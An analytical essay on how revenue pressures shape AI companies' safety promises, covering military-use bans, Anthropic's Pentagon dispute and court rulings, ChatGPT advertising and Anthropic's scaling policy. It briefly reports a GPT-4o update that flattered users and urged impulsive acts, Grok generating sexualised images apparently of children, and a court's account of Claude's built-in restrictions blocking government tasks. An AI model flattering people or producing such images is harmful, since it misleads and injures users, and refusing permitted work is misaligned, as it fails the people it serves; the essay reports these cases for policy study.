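Starting in the late 1990s, the revenue model changed for about half of US nuclear reactors. Utilities that had charged regulated prices sold the reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their electricity at wholesale market prices. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. Fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions all became less common at the reactors that had moved to market prices, and workers' exposure to radiation fell. Hausman warned that the estimates were noisy because such events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems in the data and methods and found a much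 smaller effect, which wasn't statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The safer conclusion is that selling at market prices didn't measurably harm safety.

Hausman's explanation is that accidents had become more expensive for the owner. A reactor costs little to run once built, so at market prices every hour of shutdown loses a large profit. Under the old system, regulators let utilities recover their costs, so utilities had less reason to worry about lost output. The new owners had a stronger financial incentive to keep the promise to run a safe plant, though they may have cared no more about safety than the old ones did.

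The same incentive could work in reverse when electricity is scarce. Taylor and Wolak put a reactor's running costs at about $15 per megawatt-hour and typical wholesale prices at $50 to $60, but prices in Texas reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. A reactor producing 1,000 megawatts would normally earn about $40,000 an hour above its running costs, but almost $3 million an hour at the Texas peak. Its owner might then be tempted to postpone a repair. An AI company that has promised to withhold a dangerous model could likewise be tempted to release it.

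### Where the comparison with AI companies breaks down

Researchers could study these industries because someone kept records. Two agencies rated the same bonds, factories reported their pollution every year, and authorities recorded each reactor's emergency shutdowns. AI companies mostly test their own models by their own methods, and scam victims may never learn which model helped write the scam. If a company weakened its testing, years might pass before outsiders could see the effect. Its revenue model might have changed several times by then, whereas S&P's switch in 1974 gave researchers a clear date for comparing ratings before and after.

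AI companies also have less reason than nuclear operators to fear that one company's failure will hurt them all. Taylor and Wolak contrasted nuclear power with banking, where a scandal rarely threatens the whole industry because people think the economy needs banks. AI may already be closer to banking. A customer who loses faith in one chatbot can switch to another, so one company's failure could even help its rivals.

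A catastrophe would probably damage all AI companies, if only through new laws. But Lenox (2004) pointed out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that shared blame tempts each company to leave the effort to others. Suppose a precaution costs one AI company $300 million and saves the industry an expected $1 billion in losses, spread equally over five companies. The company that pays would get back only $200 million, so it skips the precaution, even though the five together would have been $700 million better off.

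INPO overcame this temptation under unusually favourable conditions. Its members had little reason to compete with each other, and regulated prices let them recover the cost of safety from their customers. AI companies compete for the same buyers. King and Lenox noted that antitrust law often restricts the penalties that companies in an industry can impose on each other. Those restrictions would make it harder for AI companies to copy INPO on their own. INPO was also backed by a regulator that could close a plant, whereas an AI company that skips a voluntary test can usually keep selling the model.

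## Which bans on use have held?

Outsiders can track usage bans more easily than safety tests, because companies publish the wording and usually announce the contracts that follow a change. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google all loosened or removed bans on military use. Anthropic loosened its rules too, but in 2026 it refused to give up two of them, even after the US government threatened much of its business.

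The table compares the main bans by the revenue each one blocked. Most of the figures are company estimates or contract ceilings, so they are rough.

| Ban | Revenue it blocked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "military and warfare" | Unknown; its first Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million | Dropped in January 2024, though a ban on weapons remains |
| Google: weapons and some surveillance | Up to $250 million a year from one project, by its sales staff's estimate | Dropped in February 2025 |
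| Meta: military use of Llama | No direct sales, since Llama is free | Weakened in November 2024 |
| Anthropic: mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | A contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly billions from other customers | Held |
| Anthropic: Chinese-controlled companies | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | Held |
| All five companies: biological weapons and child abuse material | Almost no lawful sales | Held in writing, with uneven enforcement |

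If lost sales decided everything, Meta's ban should have been one of the safest and Anthropic's should have been among the first to go.

### How three companies opened up to the military

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then removed "military and warfare" from the policy, but still told customers not to "develop or use weapons". It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. Its first Pentagon contract, worth $200 million, followed in June 2025. OpenAI had changed its rule well before either deal, as we would expect of a company that anticipated the sales. But the contract was worth only about 1.5% of its 2025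 revenue, so it alone is a weak motive.

Google's ban began with staff protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. After employees learned in early 2018 that the company was helping with the project, thousands signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would let the contract lapse, and it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". According to leaked emails, Google's sales staff had expected income from the project to grow from $15 million to $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was about 0.2% of the advertising company's revenue, so the promise cost it little.

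Google's list of forbidden AI applications soon became more expensive to keep. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles (it also lacked some of the required security certifications). Cloud computing grew from about 4% of Google's revenue in 2018 to 12% in 2024, and in 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing Pentagon cloud work worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it deleted the list. The new principles promise human oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which leaves Google to decide case by case. Its agreement with the Pentagon came five months later. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

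This is the best evidence for the revenue explanation among the military bans, because Google's revenue model changed before its promise did. But it isn't conclusive. Google's leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI, and Donald Trump had returned to the White House two weeks before the deletion. OpenAI and Meta had also relaxed their military bans by then, so Google was losing work to competitors by keeping its own.

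Revenue explains Meta's case less well. Its licence for Llama forbade use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Meta exempted US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, and later extended the exemption to some allies. Meta earned nothing directly from the change. Days before the first exemption, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama without permission. Meta may have wanted to show Washington that freely available models could help America as well as its rivals.

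Goodwill from a government that regulates you is certainly worth money, but counting it as revenue after the fact would make the argument circular.

### The two bans Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Two bans remained, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

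The fullest account of the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

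The bans themselves seem to have blocked very little revenue. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, they had never affected a government mission. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. That made even narrow bans expensive, because the Pentagon refused to buy anything from Anthropic while they remained.

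On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, everyone affiliated with it and every other federal agency. Congress created the label so the Pentagon could exclude suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Hegseth also raised the opposite possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential and compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

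Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Anthropic responded that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses.

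The private negotiations continued after Hegseth formally applied the label. The next day, 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close here", but the two sides did not reach a deal.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed

Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for classified networks. Its contract allowed use "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said it still barred three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people. It said it would enforce these bans by running the models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff involved.

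OpenAI's wording was weaker than Anthropic's. The clause on autonomous weapons applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control, so it added little to existing rules. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". OpenAI argued that its technical controls gave more protection than a usage policy could, and this argument has some merit. Lin found that Anthropic's bans were purely contractual, since Anthropic could neither see what Pentagon users asked Claude nor shut down a deployed model.

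After a public backlash, OpenAI added a clause saying that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Sam Altman, its chief executive, conceded that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Public pressure therefore restored some limits on use, though the word "intentionally" leaves the clause open to dispute.

Google reportedly signed its own classified agreement in April 2026, covering "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly says that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto the government's decisions. The Pentagon could now buy from two of Anthropic's largest competitors on terms close to those Anthropic had refused.

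### How much money was at risk?

Anthropic's two-year Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of the roughly $4.6 billion the company earned in 2025.

The threat to other business was much larger. In court filings quoted by The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, finance chief Krishna Rao projected that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from Pentagon-related work alone. He said the government's actions could cost the whole company "multiple billions of dollars", allowing for the chance that customers would read the order broadly and leave. Even $2 billion would have been over 40% of what Anthropic earned in 2025.

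Anthropic was asking for an emergency court order when it gave these figures, so it had a reason to emphasise the damage. Still, more than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic tried to limit the damage by telling customers that the formal label covered only Claude's direct use in Pentagon contracts.

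Penalties were a reason to keep a promise in the inequality for when a promise pays, but here the government threatened to penalise a company for keeping one.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged each use in a separate court. Lin's court in California heard the challenge to the label under the older law, to Trump's government-wide ban and to Hegseth's order to contractors. On 26 March Lin suspended all three while the case continued.

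On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The label also did not fit the law it relied on, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin also could not reconcile the label with the government's behaviour. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and in April officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

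The other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concerned a 2018 supply chain law and went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September, the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, as Stanciuc explained in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

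The two courts interpreted some of the same events differently. One refusal occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin treated it as a problem that Anthropic had promptly helped fix, and saw no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the result.

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. Together they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies may still buy from Anthropic, and defence contractors may still use Claude for unrelated business. The Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 law has been in force throughout because the appeals court refused in April to suspend it. That court described the potential harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation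 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

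Anthropic told the court that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, other AI companies deciding whether to keep a ban on use will have to consider their sales to military contractors as well as to the military. Some cautious contractors may leave anyway. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

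### Did principle or customers decide?

The case that Anthropic acted on principle rests mainly on the timing of its refusal. It refused after Hegseth had spelled out the punishment and before anyone could know how the public would react. The harm from mass surveillance or an unreliable weapon would fall mostly on outsiders, and a rival was ready to take the sale. A purely commercial company would probably weaken or drop a ban under those conditions.

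Anthropic had also turned down similar work before. Semafor reported in September 2025 that the company had refused requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because its rules prohibited domestic surveillance. If Anthropic were bluffing for publicity, it could have done so when less money was at stake.

Commercial interests may explain why Anthropic didn't give in. The journalist Barbara Booth reported that Claude then overtook ChatGPT on 28 February to become the most popular free app on Apple's US chart. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US removals of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled that day. Anthropic sells itself as the safety-minded AI company, so giving in might have damaged its reputation more than the same decision damaged OpenAI's. It had also just raised $30 billion from investors and could afford a dispute. In the negotiations, it gave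 up most of its restrictions and kept two that it could easily defend in public.

Whether subscriptions from the new users could have replaced the revenue lost through the refusal depends on which loss we count. If each new subscriber paid $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 1.25 million of them for a year to replace $300 million of Pentagon-related revenue, which seems achievable for a popular app. To replace $2 billion, it would need more than 8 million, and most people who download a free app never pay for it. Serving subscribers also costs money, so the true numbers would be higher.

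But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and those that contacted the company about the label were frightened. Anthropic's sales grew enormously in 2026, but Booth attributed much of its momentum to Claude Code, a tool for programmers that was already growing fast. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began. Lin answered that the rise reflected the order suspending the punishment and did not show that the punishment would have been harmless.

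Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI makes the revenue explanation look even weaker. Anthropic had more to lose from Hegseth's threat because it depended more on business customers, some of them military contractors, while OpenAI depended more on consumers and so had more to lose from a public backlash. Based on revenue alone, we might have expected OpenAI to refuse and Anthropic to sign.

Principle better explains why Anthropic refused, while the revenue model helps explain how it could survive refusing. The Pentagon was a small customer, and other parts of the government still wanted the company's product. But Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month, so Anthropic never had to hold its position while contractors left in large numbers. Its leaders may well have expected a court to step in. If so, the refusal was less risky than it looked, and is weaker evidence of what they would have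 done if the courts had sided with the government from the start.

### Bans that block few lawful sales

All five companies forbid customers to use their models to make biological weapons or child abuse material. These bans have survived every revision of the companies' usage rules, including those that allowed military use. This is unsurprising, since the bans lose the companies almost no lawful sales, and a company that removed them might face prosecution.

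Enforcing the bans costs money. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. The filters can also block harmless questions from biologists, who may then switch to a competitor. A company that cared only about sales would be tempted to keep the ban but spend less on the filters.

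xAI's terms prohibited the sexualisation of children, but around the start of 2026 users of the social network X got the company's chatbot, Grok, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about 23,000 of the images made over 11 days appeared to show children. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, then introduced tighter technical limits a few days later, after regulators in several countries had begun to investigate. The law seems to have done more than xAI's own rule to limit these images.

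### Turning away Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic had refused to serve customers inside China, but Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it banned any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it doesn't serve. It was the first major American AI company to announce such a rule. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

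If that meant $200 million to $300 million, it was between 4% and 7% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. By that estimate, the company gave up more than it earned from its Pentagon agreement, and it did so without an ultimatum. The customers could also buy access legally, so Anthropic lost legitimate business, unlike the sales that a ban on biological weapons prevents.

Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services. It also openly gave a commercial reason, which was that Chinese companies could train competing models on Claude's answers (a technique called distillation). In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Losing $300 million in sales could be worthwhile if it delayed a competitor that would otherwise take billions.

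The ban also suited US officials who wanted to slow China's progress in AI, whereas the Pentagon dispute put Anthropic in conflict with the US government. The China ban is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic acted on principle, even though its immediate cost was larger and more certain.

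## What did advertising change at OpenAI and its rivals?

In 2026 OpenAI gained a new kind of paying customer when it began selling advertisements in ChatGPT. Sam Altman had described the danger in a talk at Harvard in 2024. He said that advertisements "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with the company's and called them a "last resort", according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026). (Tubefilter dates the talk to October, but Josephy and Ravi, in *'That's the Miracle'*, had reported on it in May.)

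Altman gradually changed his mind about advertising. In March 2025 he still preferred the idea of a 2% fee on purchases made through ChatGPT. By that autumn he was praising Instagram's ads, as Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman's ChatGPT pivot* recounted, and OpenAI was counting on $1 billion from its free users in 2026.

### From a test to $3 billion a year

On 16 January 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that the company would test advertisements. Adults in the United States who used the free plan or Go, which cost $8 a month, would see them below some answers. The more expensive plans would have no advertisements.

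OpenAI needed the money from advertising. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) cited internal documents projecting a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. The company took in $20 billion in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, while Altman spoke of spending commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, nearly nine times its 2025 revenue. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) also linked the decision to test ads to a possible public offering.

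The test began on 9 February, and within six weeks advertising revenue was running at $100 million a year, PPC Land reported. OpenAI added Canada, Australia and New Zealand in April. By 11 August it had launched advertisements in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and 31 European countries followed later that month. By October it was selling them in 83 countries to more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

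OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that annualized advertising revenue had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure is about 6% of OpenAI's total, up from 2% in August, though it may not last beyond the shopping season. If sales grew steadily between the reported dates, OpenAI had actually earned only about $600 million from advertising by the end of November, a quarter of what PPC Land (2026) described as the company's internal target of $2.4 billion for the year.

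### Which of the January promises held?

Simo's announcement set out five principles, along with limits on who would see advertisements and where. One principle, that advertising supports OpenAI's mission, is too vague to test. The table compares the other promises with OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, and its user help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*.

| January promise | Position by November | Outcome |
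|---|---|---|
| Advertisements don't influence answers | Same promise | Held in writing, but outsiders can't check |
| Advertisements are separate from answers and labelled | Same promise, extended to a format that appears while ChatGPT makes an image | Held |
| OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data | Same promise; advertisers get totals, such as views and clicks | Held in writing, but outsiders can't fully check |
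| Users can turn off personalisation and can always find a way to avoid advertisements | Both options remain | Held |
| OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT | Same promise | Held in writing, but outsiders can't check |
| No advertisements near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics | OpenAI no longer blocks them by default near medical, legal and financial advice | Weakened |
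| Only logged-in adults see advertisements | People without accounts see them too; OpenAI still excludes accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s | Weakened |

OpenAI narrowed its rule on sensitive topics in April, about two months after the first advertisements appeared. Someone asking which blood pressure monitor to buy might now see an advertisement, while someone describing their own heart disease should not. The November policy also bars advertisements from conversations about grief, loneliness, serious money trouble or emotional dependence on ChatGPT. It gives people in distress more specific protection than the January announcement did, but weaker protection to people who just want medical or financial advice.

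OpenAI also accepted more kinds of advertiser. It excluded health and financial services when ads launched, Information Age reported, but it now approves some American advertisers in both fields. It began accepting ads from licensed American lawyers in August.

The research firm SE Ranking gave ChatGPT 50,006 shopping-related prompts in July and found advertisements on 28.69% of those about healthcare. Its figure for AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, was 2.64%. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, this doesn't prove OpenAI broke its rules, because the prompts were commercial queries, not personal health conversations. The comparison with Google is also inexact because SE Ranking used a different set of searches there.

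OpenAI didn't strictly break its promise on sensitive topics, because it had described that limit as a rule for the test and wrote in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it would expand as its safeguards matured. But the two promises it narrowed are the ones that most obviously cost it sales. The rule on sensitive topics kept ads out of conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, and the rule on logged-in adults kept them away from a whole group of users. We would expect this if revenue decides which promises last.

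OpenAI changed some practices without changing the wording of its principles. In February it said it would show the most relevant advertisement first, but it now also considers how much each advertiser bids. It had also promised guardrails against narrow targeting, but by August it was offering custom audiences, a tool that on other platforms lets advertisers target lists of particular people. OpenAI may have set a minimum size for those lists, which would limit the harm.

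OpenAI also loosened its privacy policy. The old version ruled out sharing personal data for targeted advertising. The version dated 30 April lets the company receive purchase data from advertisers and share some user information with marketing partners. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*, OpenAI gives those partners details such as email addresses and cookie IDs so it can promote its own products on sites like Instagram. OpenAI says it doesn't share what people write in their chats. WIRED found the tracking switched on by default in two free accounts but not for paying users. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that OpenAI protects people's data better when they pay for the service themselves.

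The most important promise, that ads won't influence answers, is also the hardest to check. The NYU Stern Center argued that users can't tell whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product. Google's founders had the same fear about search engines in 1998. Researchers could ask the same shopping questions from free and paid accounts and compare the answers. Even if they found no differences, OpenAI might have trained one model to please advertisers and given it to everyone. An independent auditor with access to the training process could settle the question, and the NYU Stern Center proposed that regulators require such audits.

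Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the test began, wrote in the New York Times that the first advertisements would probably follow the principles. Hitzig worried more about later ones, because OpenAI was building a business that would give it strong reasons to override its rules. The changes since April fit that prediction, although none of them is evidence that advertisers have influenced answers.

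### How advertising could change the chatbot

A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month whether they ask ten questions or a thousand. Each extra answer uses computing power but brings in no extra revenue, so heavy use costs OpenAI money. Advertising can bring in revenue from that extra use.

At launch OpenAI charged advertisers $60 per 1,000 views, or six cents a view. If one answer in ten carried an advertisement, the average answer would earn 0.6 cents, so longer conversations would be profitable only if an answer cost less than that to produce. The incentive to keep people talking may therefore be weak today, but it will get stronger as computing gets cheaper.

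By the end of August, most ad campaigns used bids based on clicks or on results such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). A shoe company that pays by the click owes nothing for a long chat if the user never clicks its ad. This pricing rewards OpenAI for changing what people do, rather than for holding their attention, as charging by the view would.

OpenAI says its advertising system is separate from the model that writes the answers. The incentive to earn ad revenue could still affect the model through the people who choose which version to release. If OpenAI tested two versions on the public and the more flattering one led to longer chats and more clicks, managers could launch that version without any request from an advertiser.

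Subscriptions don't remove the temptation entirely. A subscriber who feels attached to a chatbot is more likely to renew, even if that subscriber is expensive to serve. In July 2025 xAI gave Grok a flirtatious animated companion, which it offered first to paying subscribers.

### Did advertising cause the changes people feared?

Critics have pointed to three decisions as signs that OpenAI was putting engagement ahead of safety. All three came before the first advertisement.

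OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework tracked four dangers, including persuasion, which is a model's ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 and said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader problem for society and regulators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was not even on the new list of risks for further research. He thought its inclusion had been one of the best things about the original framework.

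OpenAI may have had a simpler commercial motive than advertising to stop measuring persuasion. Its 2023 framework barred it from releasing a model that still rated "high" on any tracked risk after safeguards, and recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A rating one level higher could have blocked a launch, which would have been expensive under any revenue model. Altman had also said only a month before the change that he didn't much like advertising, which makes plans to sell ads a less likely explanation.

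Ten days after that change, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

The flattery came partly from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main training signal, The Decoder reported. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the new version because people in its trials liked it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI had no advertisers when it let short-term approval outweigh its experts' doubts, so advertising can't be the cause. Similar trials could do more damage now that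 approval may also bring in clicks.

The quick withdrawal also fits the theory that companies keep their promises when users can see the harm from breaking them. The update was so obviously flattering that users complained at once, and a slightly less flattering one might well have stayed in place.

The third decision was about erotica, where advertising gives OpenAI a reason for restraint as well as a reason to keep people using ChatGPT. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI postponed the launch to early 2026, and in March it reportedly shelved the plan indefinitely after staff and investors objected. Sexual content might well hold people's attention, but most brands don't want to appear next to it. OpenAI's policy bars advertisements from sexual or erotic conversations, and bars dating apps and adult services from advertising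 at all. Each erotic chat would therefore use computing power without earning anything from advertisers, though it might help to sell subscriptions. It's hard to know whether this influenced the decision to shelve the plan, since the reported objections were about harm.

The timing doesn't completely rule out advertising as a cause, because a company can change its rules in anticipation of new income. OpenAI was already preparing to make money from free users when Altman announced the plan for erotica in October 2025. But the evidence that advertising weakened OpenAI's promises is much stronger for its rules about advertisements than for these three decisions.

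### Who can afford to refuse advertising?

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, and it bought airtime during the Super Bowl to publicize the promise. The campaign showed chatbots interrupting personal conversations with sales pitches and used the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Search Engine Journal reported that Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest", saying OpenAI would never run advertisements that way.

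Anthropic has kept the promise so far, but it probably gives up little revenue by doing so. At its December peak, OpenAI's advertising brought in about $2.50 a year per weekly user. If Claude had 100 million free users and earned the same from each, Anthropic would make $250 million a year, or about 0.4% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter. Advertisements might also put off business customers, who supply most of Anthropic's income, and the promise gave the company a memorable way to attack a rival. A company that cared only about profit would probably have made the same promise. Anthropic also left itself free to change its mind by saying that it would explain its reasons if it ever reconsidered.

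Google and Meta already had to satisfy advertisers. Google has put advertisements in AI Mode, but Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI research, said in January 2026 that the company had no plans for them in the separate Gemini app. Google can wait because it makes such large advertising profits elsewhere.

Meta uses what people type or say to its AI to choose advertisements for them on its social networks. According to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), Meta promised not to use conversations about subjects such as health, political views and sexual orientation, but did not specify how it would identify those conversations. Meta also excluded users in the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from this targeting. OpenAI also initially withheld personalised advertisements from most of Europe. Both companies seem to have been more careful where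 privacy law is strict.

xAI has gone furthest in its stated plans. In August 2025 Elon Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, which is close to what OpenAI promises never to allow. Musk said the money would help pay for the expensive chips that run the chatbot.

### Does advertising pay for free access?

OpenAI tells its critics that advertising lets people who can't pay use better AI. Friar argued at Davos that OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone, not only paying customers, and that the company needs a strong business model to do so, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026). Altman made a similar point when he accused Anthropic of selling an expensive product to rich people.

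This is partly true. Free users can turn off advertisements, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation, so accepting advertisements may be a good deal for a student who can't afford $20 a month.

But advertising pays for only a small part of OpenAI's costs. Even $3 billion a year is less than 4% of what the company was spending in the third quarter of 2026, so investors and paying customers still fund most of the free service. In 2024 Altman wanted people who could afford ChatGPT to pay for those who couldn't. Advertising would have to grow many times larger to replace that arrangement, and OpenAI would then have much more to lose by turning an advertiser away.

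## Do companies still test for danger, and would they stop if a test failed?

OpenAI's rules about advertisements cost it some sales, but a promise to stop training could cost a company far more. Such promises are usually if-then commitments, meaning the company will stop if a test shows danger. Companies still run the tests, though often faster and with more freedom to choose the method. Most of the promises to stop have disappeared or now depend on what rivals do.

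### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause and tied that promise to tiered safeguards called AI Safety Levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, traces what became of the promise.

The promise had an exception from the start. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it, so that the company could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be binding. Williams and Freund criticised Anthropic for not correcting them.

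| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards weren't ready | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause | An extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals; no general promise to pause | None needed |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | The same, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | None needed |

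Anthropic has added promised safeguards when it could afford them. In May 2025 it applied its third level of safeguards, known as ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards included tighter security and costly filters on what the model reads and writes. About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that users tricking the model were the bigger danger. The commitment led to real spending, though Anthropic had first made it easier to meet, and it never led to a pause.

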